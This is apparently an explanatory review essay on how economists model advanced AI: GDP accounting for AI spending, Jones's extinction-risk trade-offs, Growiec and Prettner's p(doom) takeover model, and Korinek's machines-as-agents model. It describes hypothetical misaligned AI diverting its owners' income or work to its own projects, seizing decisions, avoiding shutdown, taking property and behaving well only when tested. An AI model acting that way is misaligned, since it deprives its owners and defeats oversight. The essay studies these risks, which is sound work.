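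AI systems could also divert their work rather than the income. Suppose they spend a quarter of their working time on their own project. In Restrepo's long-run economy, output is proportional to compute, so the AI contribution drops from 60 to 45 and total output drops to 85. (With a Cobb–Douglas formula and an exponent of 0.6 on AI, it would drop to about 84.) People are about as badly off as when the systems diverted income, but the loss is visible in the output figures, so somebody would probably look for the cause.

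Most of the models in this section could represent diverted work as lower productivity. Diverted income is harder to fit in, because output stays the same but no longer determines how much people get. A forecast of growth with AGI can therefore be right about output and still mislead readers who take it as a forecast of how well off people will be.

### Whether an AI system can consume

The figure of 100 depends on how statisticians classify what the AI systems buy. GDP counts final goods, which somebody buys to consume or to invest. It leaves out intermediate inputs, which firms use up in making something else. If the AI systems spend their 15 units renting computers in their companies' names, statisticians would treat the rentals as an ordinary business expense, which is an intermediate input, and GDP would be 85. If the systems buy the computers outright, the purchase counts as investment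 and GDP is 100, although people command 85 in both cases.

Byrnes asked whether the economy would collapse if people spent their spending money on ambitious projects such as rockets instead of films and fast cars, and thought it obvious that it would not. One of his readers replied that it depends on what the spenders intended. If people buy rockets for their own satisfaction, the rockets are consumption and nothing is wrong. If every large company put its funds into rockets that will never make a profit, banks and bondholders would have to revalue their holdings, and most people would call the result a collapse. The reader concluded that an AI system's spending is final consumption only if the system has preferences independent of its owners' preferences. Otherwise, its gains and losses are simply the owners'.

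Byrnes answered that this is bookkeeping, and that we can ask directly whether a growing number of AGI systems are trying to make cancer cures, which people value, or enormous paperclip factories, which only a misaligned system would value. He is right that the label changes nothing in the world. But the reader had good reason to care about it, because economists want to use this year's GDP to help predict next year's, and for that they need to know what the buyers are trying to do.

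GDP would be an especially poor warning sign of misalignment, because misaligned AI systems could make it grow faster. Trammell and Patel point out that in an economy where capital does all the work, growth depends on the share of income that is saved. People spend a large part of their income, so a system that diverted it and invested all of it in more machines would raise the saving rate, and GDP would grow faster than if people had kept the money.

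In the same exchange, Byrnes made a comparison with slave economies. If a farm grows 100 sacks of wheat and the farmhands eat 30, its output is counted as 70 sacks when they are enslaved, and 100 when they are free and earn the 30 sacks as wages.

Electricity for a data centre resembles the 30 sacks, since the owner willingly pays for it to keep the work going. Suppose an enslaved farmhand takes five more sacks at night and sells them to buy something he wants. A person has earned something and chosen how to spend it, but the owner's books would show only a poor harvest because he is legally property. The 15 units in the AI example are like those five sacks.

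The comparison has limits. Enslaved people were always people, so counting their food as consumption corrects a mistake about whose lives the economy was supposed to serve. Whether an AI system has a life that matters is an open question, but the owners have lost control of 15 units either way. Appetite also limits how much food a farmhand can eat, while no such limit applies to how many computers an AI system can acquire.

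Writers who worry about AI also disagree about what counts as consumption. Kulveit would include anything an AI system spends on its own goals, while Mowshowitz says that AI systems do not consume in the usual sense. They disagree more about the word than about what will happen, but the word could matter to a finance ministry, because a tax on household consumption would apply to people's 85 units but not to the other 15.

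### What authors who assume full automation say about misalignment

If economists left misalignment out of other works only because they expected little from AI, it should appear in these works, but Restrepo's chapter never mentions it. Existential risk comes up only as an example of something future compute might work on, alongside asteroids and fusion energy. Near the start, Restrepo clarifies three points about his definition of AGI without addressing whether the systems will do what their owners want. He explains that a task AI can do may still not be worth automating, that computers can control the machines needed for physical work, and that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch.

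He almost certainly knew about the issue. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, probably the best-known book about the danger of AI with aims of its own, for an estimate of future computing power. He also mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity, as an example of how writers imagine AGI transforming the economy. He has sat on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

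Trammell and Patel come closer to a disclaimer. They write that they only want to explore what follows from a particular model of inequality, and that they won't try to reconcile their lessons with every thought one might have about AGI. But they don't list alignment among the things they set aside. The dangers they do discuss come from people, such as a ruling elite whose robotic army obeys its commands or a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus.

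They also revised the essay several times in January 2026, correcting a figure for wealth inequality, defining full automation more carefully and answering economists on the efficiency of different taxes. None of the dated changes addresses whether people would remain the owners, although Mowshowitz had raised this the week the essay came out. He had granted that the conclusion follows once you add the missing assumptions, including that people still hold most of the capital and that everyone respects their property. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who found it odd that AI would acquire such fantastic abilities and still be subject to human control and 2025 property law.

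Korinek remains the exception, since he has modelled full automation with Suh and has also urged economists to work on alignment.

These cases rule out some explanations for economists' silence on misalignment. These writers assume that AI will become capable, so doubt about its capability cannot explain the omission. Journals cannot have been the obstacle for Trammell and Patel, who published their essay on Trammell's own blog, and Restrepo wrote for a conference volume about transformative AI, where the topic was at least welcome. The remaining explanations are modelling habits and a deliberate decision to hold alignment fixed. Habit seems the better explanation, because these writers state their other assumptions carefully and would probably have stated that one too.

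Economists may treat AI as a factor of production out of habit without mistaking it for ordinary equipment like a tractor. They may think it too obvious to state that the machines will obey. The evidence is also only a handful of works, one of which critics picked out because it annoyed them.

Kulveit put the odds that the unstated assumptions in Trammell's essay hold at around one in a hundred, and the odds for Acemoglu's forecast at around one in a thousand, but he gave no calculation for either number. A reader of Kulveit's essay thought Trammell needed to add only one sentence, saying that he assumes a great solution to alignment and the survival of today's laws and markets. Kulveit replied that the sentence would not cover everything, because an AI system can be aligned to something that isn't a living person.

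In his example, a wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation for scientific progress and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians of its mission. The systems do exactly what the philanthropist asked. They make discoveries, keep the patents and reinvest the proceeds, even if he later changes his mind. Most people would not call these systems misaligned, yet nobody alive receives the income or has any say over it. If such foundations collected a quarter of the 60 units that AI earns, people would command 85 units, the same as when the AI systems diverted the money.

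## Catastrophe as a probability in growth models

Some growth economists have put catastrophe into their models without giving AI any aims. AI remains an input that raises output, and the economist adds a probability that using it kills everyone. The best-known example is by Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote a 2019 paper on whether automated research could make growth explode. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked what risk of extinction such growth would be worth. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

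### A gamble on growth

In the simplest model, an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how many years society runs a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, it enjoys the higher consumption forever. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

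The planner needs to compare lives with consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumed in a year. Measured in years of consumption, one more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 0.06 (a 1% chance of losing 6) and a gain of 0.10, so the planner goes ahead.

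As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops when

v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth that AI brings, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Here g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If c is consumption relative to today, the calculation goes as follows:

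1. The value of a year of life is v = 6 + ln c.
2. Setting this equal to 10 gives ln c = 4, so consumption rises about 55-fold.
3. At 10% growth a year, this takes 4/0.10 = 40 years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1% risk a year is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and logarithmic utility has γ = 1. With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the previous one. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher than today. The accepted risk is 4% with γ = 2 and 2% with γ = 3.

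The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on, even under logarithmic utility.

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, and his formula makes the difference quite large. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would refuse to run the AI. Someone living on half the average consumption has a v of only 2.5 and would want to run it for more than five years, at a total extinction risk of about 10%. A model with a single planner does not show this disagreement.

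### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, all the risk comes when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
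| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7% because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, no amount of consumption can give a person more than 7 units of utility a year, and the average American already has 6. Infinite consumption would add one more unit, but ordinary growth would have delivered about half of that anyway, after discounting. The remaining gain is about half a unit out of 7, or 7.1%.

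The value of longer lives isn't limited in this way. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer can be better off accepting some risk of dying from AI, because both risks are measured in deaths. Concern for the distant future can even strengthen the case for taking the risk, since future generations would live longer too. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the planner accepts a risk above 90% to halve the death rate, whether AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite.

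Few people would endorse that gamble, probably because Jones's planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges this assumption. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody is left to recover, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

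At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spending would remove only some of the risk, so a first estimate multiplies three numbers:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The first 0.01 is the effectiveness of safety spending, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The second 0.01 is the 1% risk. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives a suggested spending level of about 1.8% of GDP.

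The full model gives larger figures. In its central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tried, even when he gives no weight to future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to an interview by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026).

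Jones's estimates of the value of life are fairly standard, and surveys of AI researchers give him some basis for the size of the risk. His figure for the effectiveness of spending is mostly a guess, and his results depend heavily on it. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, instead of half, optimal spending in his central case falls to zero. Jones says that spending can be unjustified when the risk is low and the means of reducing it are poor, but in this example poor means alone are enough to rule out spending, with the risk still at 1%.

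Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes. They list AI disasters beside nuclear wars and pandemics, and their case for spending more doesn't depend on AI being a special kind of danger.

### Going faster, waiting, and watching interest rates

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can lower the total risk. Jones describes their idea as a "time of perils", in which a society is advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and give up more of it for safety, and faster growth brings them to that point sooner.

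Suppose the dangerous period carries a risk of 0.1% a year. If it lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. Halving its length lowers the risk to about 4.9%. Shortening the period reduces the risk if the danger comes from time spent in a vulnerable state, such as having nuclear weapons but no good defences. If each new invention is itself dangerous, doubling the pace of invention brings the same inventions in half the time, and the total risk doesn't change. The argument also holds only if people still control safety spending when they become rich enough to want it.

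In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are hard to reverse. In an example with invented numbers, a technology has a 50% chance of being safe, and society will learn next year whether it is. Using it this year brings a benefit of 10. If it is safe, later years bring a benefit of 100. If it is harmful, using it this year causes permanent damage of 40.

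Adopting now is worth 10 + 50 − 20 = 40 on average. Waiting is worth 50, because society adopts only if the news is good. If people could undo the damage for free, adopting now would be worth 60, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting.

This conflicts less with Aschenbrenner and Trammell than it seems to. Waiting is valuable if people learn something in the meantime, but speed can also be valuable if the present is dangerous and people will use their added wealth to pay for protection. For AI, the value of waiting depends partly on how much a year's delay would teach us about how advanced systems behave.

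Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence of what investors expect in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is the rate left after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract their money. People who expect to be dead soon have little reason to save either. In the standard formula,

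r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate and ρ is people's impatience. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it rises to 8%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, whether aligned or not. Investors could be wrong, and rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing. Even when rates do reflect expectations about AI, a high rate could mean that investors expect it to make everyone rich or that they expect it to kill everyone, and economists could not tell which from the rate alone.

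### A takeover in four steps

The most detailed account of how AI might cause extinction comes from the paper whose long run of rejections Growiec described. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated it in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They build it from four probabilities:

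- p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, so people can no longer interfere.
- p3 is the chance that its goals are misaligned when it takes over.
- p4 is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible, meaning that it will not adjust those goals when they turn out to be flawed.

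The result is

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every probability is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If transformative AI is certain, takeover has an 80% chance, and the other two probabilities are 10%, p(doom) is about 15%. These totals are close, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second, so p(doom) alone leaves out most of what a planner would want to know.

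Growiec and Prettner think a takeover is likely for two reasons. Competition pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to faster machines, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They also think explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. In their numerical comparison, the planner therefore chooses between growth of, say, 30% a year with a takeover and 1.75% without one. If people could have fast growth and stay in control, a takeover would be a much worse choice.

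After a takeover, things can go wrong in five ways:

1. The AI cares only about something useless to people, such as paperclips, and uses all the energy and materials for that.
2. Its idea of human consumption is too narrow. It provides some goods but omits one that people need to survive, such as fresh water. If separating the two requires new technology, everybody is fine until the AI invents it.
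3. Its idea of consumption is too wide and includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug.
4. Rapid growth has side effects that build up, and the AI's fixed goals give it no reason to deal with them.
5. The AI stops working after people have become unable to live without it.

The fourth case reverses the hopeful argument about speed. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, rich people choose to give up consumption for safety. In the fourth case, the AI makes that choice. If its goals ignored the danger when people lost the ability to change them, it never gives up consumption for safety, and extinction eventually becomes certain.

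### When the planner says no

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, which put a ceiling on utility. They cite estimates of how people behave towards risk, and their central case uses γ = 1.5. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner develops transformative AI only under strict conditions:

- If the risk is of immediate extinction, it must be below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.)
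- If extinction is certain but delayed, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and the AI might also turn lethal after 50 years because it is not corrigible, the chance of non-corrigibility must be below 1.2%.
- If the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops it.

Under logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 45%. Growiec and Prettner consider the less cautious values somewhat realistic, because the decision may be made by a few company heads and politicians, who seem unusually willing to take risks.

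The 0.28% also depends on a less discussed assumption that utility is zero at bare subsistence. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ = 1.5, they already have 99.5% of the highest utility possible, so no amount of growth can add much. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. With Jones's figures for consumption and remaining years, a 40-year-old's life would be worth nearly $700 million instead of $10 million.

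If today's consumption were 16 times subsistence, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones. With the rest of the central case unchanged, the tolerated risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. That is a much looser standard of safety, though it still rules out AI with the 19% p(doom) of the even-odds example.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds when growth is 30% a year. Consumption then grows eightfold in about seven years, so a society that gave up seven-eighths of it would always live as it otherwise would have seven years earlier.

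Growiec and Prettner also claim that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption at the very low risk suggested by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. But their calculation assumes that a takeover has already happened, with a 1% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance of non-corrigibility, for a total risk of about 2%. Their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a p(doom) of 0.01%, mainly because they assume there that a takeover is very unlikely.

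If the takeover odds are put back in, with growth still at 30% and the discount rate at 3%, the payment falls from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. For the United States alone, that would still be roughly $27 billion a year at 2023 consumption. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but their conclusion that it is too low doesn't depend on the extreme figures.

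### Would an asteroid change the equations?

These papers show that some economists did consider the risk. Jones writes explicitly about a superintelligence misaligned with human values. He took the idea from AI researchers and people such as Nick Bostrom rather than from growth theory, but treating AI as an input did not stop him from recognizing the danger. However, it let him write a paper about that danger without specifying the AI's goals.

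Jones's calculation for AI would apply unchanged to a mining company that towed metal-rich asteroids into orbit around the Earth. Suppose each year of towing raised consumption by 10% and carried a 1% chance that an asteroid would fall and kill everyone. Under logarithmic utility, Jones's planner would let the company continue for 40 years, the same as for AI.

Jones would probably not object, since he writes that his later model of safety spending "could readily be applied" to asteroids or climate change. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of that model, applied its reasoning to asteroids. She chose them because they too could kill everyone and because no country can keep the benefits of protection to itself. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion for a 0.0012 percentage point reduction, over ten years, in the chance of a collision that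 would wipe out its population. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for the same period.

Chevalier infers that governments may be willing to pay far less than Jones calculates they should. She also warns that other countries might leave the cost of AI safety to the United States, or take more risks when it slows down. In her discussion, governments behave strategically, but the AI, like the asteroid, does not.

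Treating catastrophe as a probability may be fine for deciding the size of a budget. A city can work out how much to spend on its fire service without a theory of combustion. But somebody has to estimate how effective the spending will be, and this estimate can move Jones's answer from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might behave differently when it is being watched. It might behave well during a test because it recognises the test, in which case more testing would achieve less than its cost suggests. The estimate of effectiveness has to account for this possibility, and the model provides no basis for choosing that estimate.

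The model also gives no guidance on how to divide the money. Jones counts both a superintelligence that escapes control and a criminal who uses AI to design a virus as sources of catastrophic risk. Vaccines would help against the virus, while research into what AI systems are trying to do would help with the superintelligence. Because the model uses a single probability of catastrophe, it doesn't distinguish between spending on one and spending on the other. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, also criticizes such work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

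Growiec and Prettner's model does better on the asteroid test because its AI maximises an objective, and an asteroid has none. In their second failure, people die because the AI's objective omits fresh water, and adding it would save them. But when Growiec and Prettner calculate welfare, they replace each failure with a probability or a date of extinction, which leaves out the objective. They also assume that nobody can interfere after the takeover, so their AI never has to consider how people will respond.

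## Machines as economic agents

In September 2018, seven years before Byrnes's essay, Korinek told an NBER meeting that economists' models treat machines as mere objects, and he offered an alternative. In the talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), he asked what an observer from another galaxy would make of the Earth. The observer would see people and machines busily interacting, and would find it hard to tell whether people control the machines or are controlled by the little black boxes they constantly check.

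Standard economics settles this by definition. Korinek proposed describing people and machines in the same terms instead:

| | People in standard models | Machines in standard models | Both, in Korinek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Agents | Objects | Entities |
| What they take from the economy | Consumption | Investment | Resources that maintain, improve or multiply them |
| What they supply | Labour | Capital | Inputs to production |
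| What determines their behaviour | Preferences | Technology | A rule mathematically equivalent to preferences |

Korinek calls what an entity takes from the economy its absorption, whether or not the entity is conscious. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, so an economist can add up what each kind gets without first deciding whether a machine can consume.

### How many people and machines an economy can support

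Korinek had worked out a simple case that January, in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short. Output in this case is

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

where T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α is its share of income. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. People and machines can do the same work, though not necessarily equally well. What the two kinds absorb adds up to output:

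X_h + X_m = Y

People and machines each have a subsistence level, the absorption per head that keeps their numbers constant. Each population grows when its absorption per head is above that level and shrinks when it is below. The frontier is the set of efficient combinations of people and machines that the economy can support indefinitely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 units of land, land earns half of all income, and each person and machine needs one unit of output a year. A person has a productivity of 1. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units.

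Now add machines that work exactly as well as people. The land still supports only 100 entities in total, so each machine takes the place of one person. If machines are four times as productive as people, there is more room:

| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As many people as possible | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| As many people as without machines | 100 | 200 | 300 |
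| Machines only | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Machines help people only if they more than pay for their own upkeep. In the economy without machines, one more worker adds just half a unit of output, because the land is crowded. (People survive because they also collect the rent on the land.) A machine costs one unit to maintain, so it has to be more than twice as productive as a person before it leaves anything over for people. Korinek's general condition is

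(1 − α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

where s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels. Below that threshold, machines and people simply compete for resources.

The second row of the table is what Korinek calls the maximum for humans. The machines earn 67 units, which just covers their upkeep. People receive 33 units in wages and 100 in rent. Their wage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 each, and most of their income now comes from rent. Korinek says we can describe this economy in two ways. Either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke", free to work for themselves but with no property. The human ownership assumption therefore puts the economy at one point on his frontier.

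The other points depend on who owns the land. In the illustration, people need to keep about 56% of it for their numbers to stay at 100. If machines own half, the economy supports 218 machines but only 93 people, even though output is 311, more than three times what it would be without machines.

In the last row, 400 machines produce 400 units and use all of them for upkeep. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to buy its goods, since machines that need electricity and spare parts also create demand. An economist who looked only at output would rank this economy first.

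Korinek also asks what happens if machines keep getting more productive. He proves that human labour and its pay both shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People stay at the maximum for humans, which means that AI systems get no property of their own.
- AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that go into the goods people consume.
- AI systems cannot do without some good that requires human labour.

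The model depends heavily on the Malthusian assumption that resources limit population. This assumption has not held in rich countries for about two centuries, because people there have far more than they need to survive and often choose to have few children. The model is more convincing for machines, because a company with more money for computers usually buys more of them.

### How machines could gain resources

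Machines can move the economy away from the maximum for humans in two ways. AI systems that start with some property can legally accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people, as in the earlier example where AI systems that reinvested everything overtook human owners. They can also take property outside the market. Korinek mentions systems that use superior intelligence to extract money from others, as well as brute force, and gives computer viruses as an example. The model shows only how many people and machines could live on what each side ends up with, not what would prevent such theft.

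He lists three policies. Governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, which technology might make cheaper to provide. They could reserve some property for people, or they could steer technological progress.

The reservation is the most unusual of these. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) describes how it might work. People start out owning scarce resources such as land. If nobody may sell these to AI systems, people can keep using them however high the price rises. Without a ban, people would be tempted to sell, because AI systems may be more patient and can earn more from the same land, and so can offer more for it. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

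The plan protects people from bad bargains but offers little protection from theft. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it assumes superintelligent AI systems will not use their powers to override property rights. They also doubt that people could enforce ownership over much more intelligent machines, and compare people in that position to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights over adults.

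### The race between people and machines

Korinek and Stiglitz describe the contest as a race in two technologies, one for turning labour into goods and one for turning goods into more people or more machines. Machines are catching up with people in the first. In the second, human biology hardly changes, while the cost of computing power has long halved roughly every two years. If the upkeep of a machine fell at the same rate, machines no better than people would reach the threshold in the illustration after two years, and after four years the land could support 133 people.

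This is why the early part of the race may look reassuring. AI systems mostly use things that people don't much care about, such as silicon, and people benefit from cheap goods. People with skills that AI developers need do especially well. Later, as machines multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, which pushes up the prices of both. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect mass starvation. People might instead decide that they can't afford the space and education for enough children to replace the population. This partly answers the objection that Malthus no longer applies to rich countries, although governments could subsidize families.

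The forecast also depends on some resource staying scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that AI might remove one limit after another, for example by collecting energy from space. That could postpone the competition for a very long time. Their scenario is best read as describing what happens if productivity grows faster than the supply of land and energy.

### An idea that few economists took up

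By 2019 Korinek was making the critics' complaint almost word for word. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, quotes him as saying that a "human-centric mindset" blinds us to what is going on in AI.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, also looked for machine absorption in the US national accounts. He reported that human consumption took 68% of GDP in the second quarter of 2018, and investment, which he counts as machine absorption, took 18%. He thought the 18% severely understated what AI systems absorb, because companies record most of it as an ordinary business expense. But investment also includes houses and tractors, so the figure is a poor measure of AI. It does show that economists could use the existing accounts to start looking for resources that go to machines.

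Modeling machines as agents posed little mathematical difficulty. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek reported that an economy with different types of agents "fits easily into our frameworks". In the same slides, he described a separate project with Stiglitz in which machines only replace workers. He could evidently switch between the two approaches depending on the question, and his later model with Suh again treated AI as capital.

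Few other economists seem to have adopted the symmetric model. Hadfield and Koh wrote in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that economists had largely focused on AI as a tool in production, citing the model by Korinek and Suh as one example. But they also describe a related 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, in which some machines copy themselves too readily and nobody can reliably tell them from good ones. These machines eventually take over production, and human consumption falls to zero. AI is still a factor of production in that model, so treating it as one doesn't by itself guarantee a reassuring result.

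Similar ideas have appeared more recently:

- *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) considers AI agents driven by survival and treats them and humans as two species competing for finite resources.
- *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) puts people and AI agents in one market and finds that the most powerful agents bring no economic benefit to weaker ones in any equilibrium.
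- *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents that needed energy to keep running began to produce and trade without instructions to do so.

In Korinek's model, productive machines can support a larger human population, which sounds more optimistic than the finding that superintelligence may be useless to people. But in the illustration, people gain only as landowners, and their wages fall by half.

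Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a talk at the American Economic Association's annual meeting, divided the development of AI into four stages. In the first, a spreadsheet calculates and a person decides. In the second, a credit-scoring system recommends and a person approves. In the third, a trading algorithm decides by itself, though people set its objective. In the fourth, an AI system interprets or sets its own objectives. He said economists have thought a lot about the first two stages but have "barely begun" to think about the other two.

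By 2018, a colleague had presented a model of machines as agents at economists' meetings, but most economists seem not to have adopted it. The model is evidence that economics could express the idea. Their failure to adopt it doesn't show that they were blind to the idea, because systems that screened job applicants or played Go gave them little practical reason to change their models in 2018, though that excuse was much weaker by 2026.

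### Hardware and software

Growiec's division of inputs into physical work and information processing, mentioned earlier, keeps AI as an input. He set it out first in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019) and then in a longer paper, *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024). The starting point is that all production requires a physical action and a set of instructions for it. This gives

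Output = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

The first group of inputs, hardware, consists of human physical labour L and physical capital K. The second, software, consists of human cognitive work H and digital software Ψ, which includes AI. Inputs within a group can replace one another, but production needs both groups.

The freight company from earlier is an extreme case of this. Suppose each delivery takes one truck and one route plan. The company has 100 trucks, and its planners can write 60 plans a day, so it makes 60 deliveries a day. More trucks would not increase deliveries. A program that writes another 40 plans a day raises deliveries to 100, but further plans are useless until the company buys more trucks. Growiec's model assumes a milder version of this, in which the scarcer input earns a disproportionate share of income.

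The framework corrects a mistake in the textbook economy, where machines are capital and more capital always raises wages. A route-planning program competes with a human planner, but classing it as capital makes it seem to raise the planner's value. *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's plain-language account, separates mechanisation, which replaces muscles, from automation, which replaces human thought and decisions. Once AI can do all the essential cognitive work, people and AI become substitutes, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and computing power and robots become the scarce inputs.

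Two equally capable route-planning programs have the same Ψ, even if one secretly sends trucks on trips that serve its own goals. Growiec starts from "purposefully initiated" physical action, which requires someone or something to have a purpose, but the equation includes only the amount of software, not whose purpose it serves.

Growiec warns that his predictions about jobs and income hold only if misaligned AI doesn't cause a catastrophe first. His slides for an AI safety seminar in February 2026 cover the production model in one part and the danger in another, based on his paper with Prettner. The AI's goals enter only in the second part. In his 2024 article on existential risk, Growiec argued that more computing power alone cannot solve the theoretical problems of alignment. Computing power drives growth in his production model, so growth alone would not make AI safe.

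### Rivalry without disobedience

Korinek's model goes further than Growiec's because its machines have something like an aim. Each kind of entity behaves as if it were trying to maintain itself and multiply. But nobody in the model gives a machine an instruction it could disobey.

In the table's row with 100 people and 200 machines, the people may have wanted more data centres and deliberately left two-thirds of output to the machines. Or AI systems may have bought the extra computers with money they were supposed to spend on something else. The equations are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know what the owners asked for and what they could check.

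In the 2019 slides, Korinek gives the example of horses, which lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until the tractor made them useless on farms. The tractors displaced horses while doing exactly what the farmers wanted. If AI displaces most people in the same way while obeying a few rich owners, the result is inequality rather than misalignment.

Korinek also applies the framework to corporations and to people who enhance themselves with technology. This breadth helps economists study who ends up with resources, but it makes the model a poor guide to misalignment. The model can also miss a misaligned system that does great harm with very few resources.

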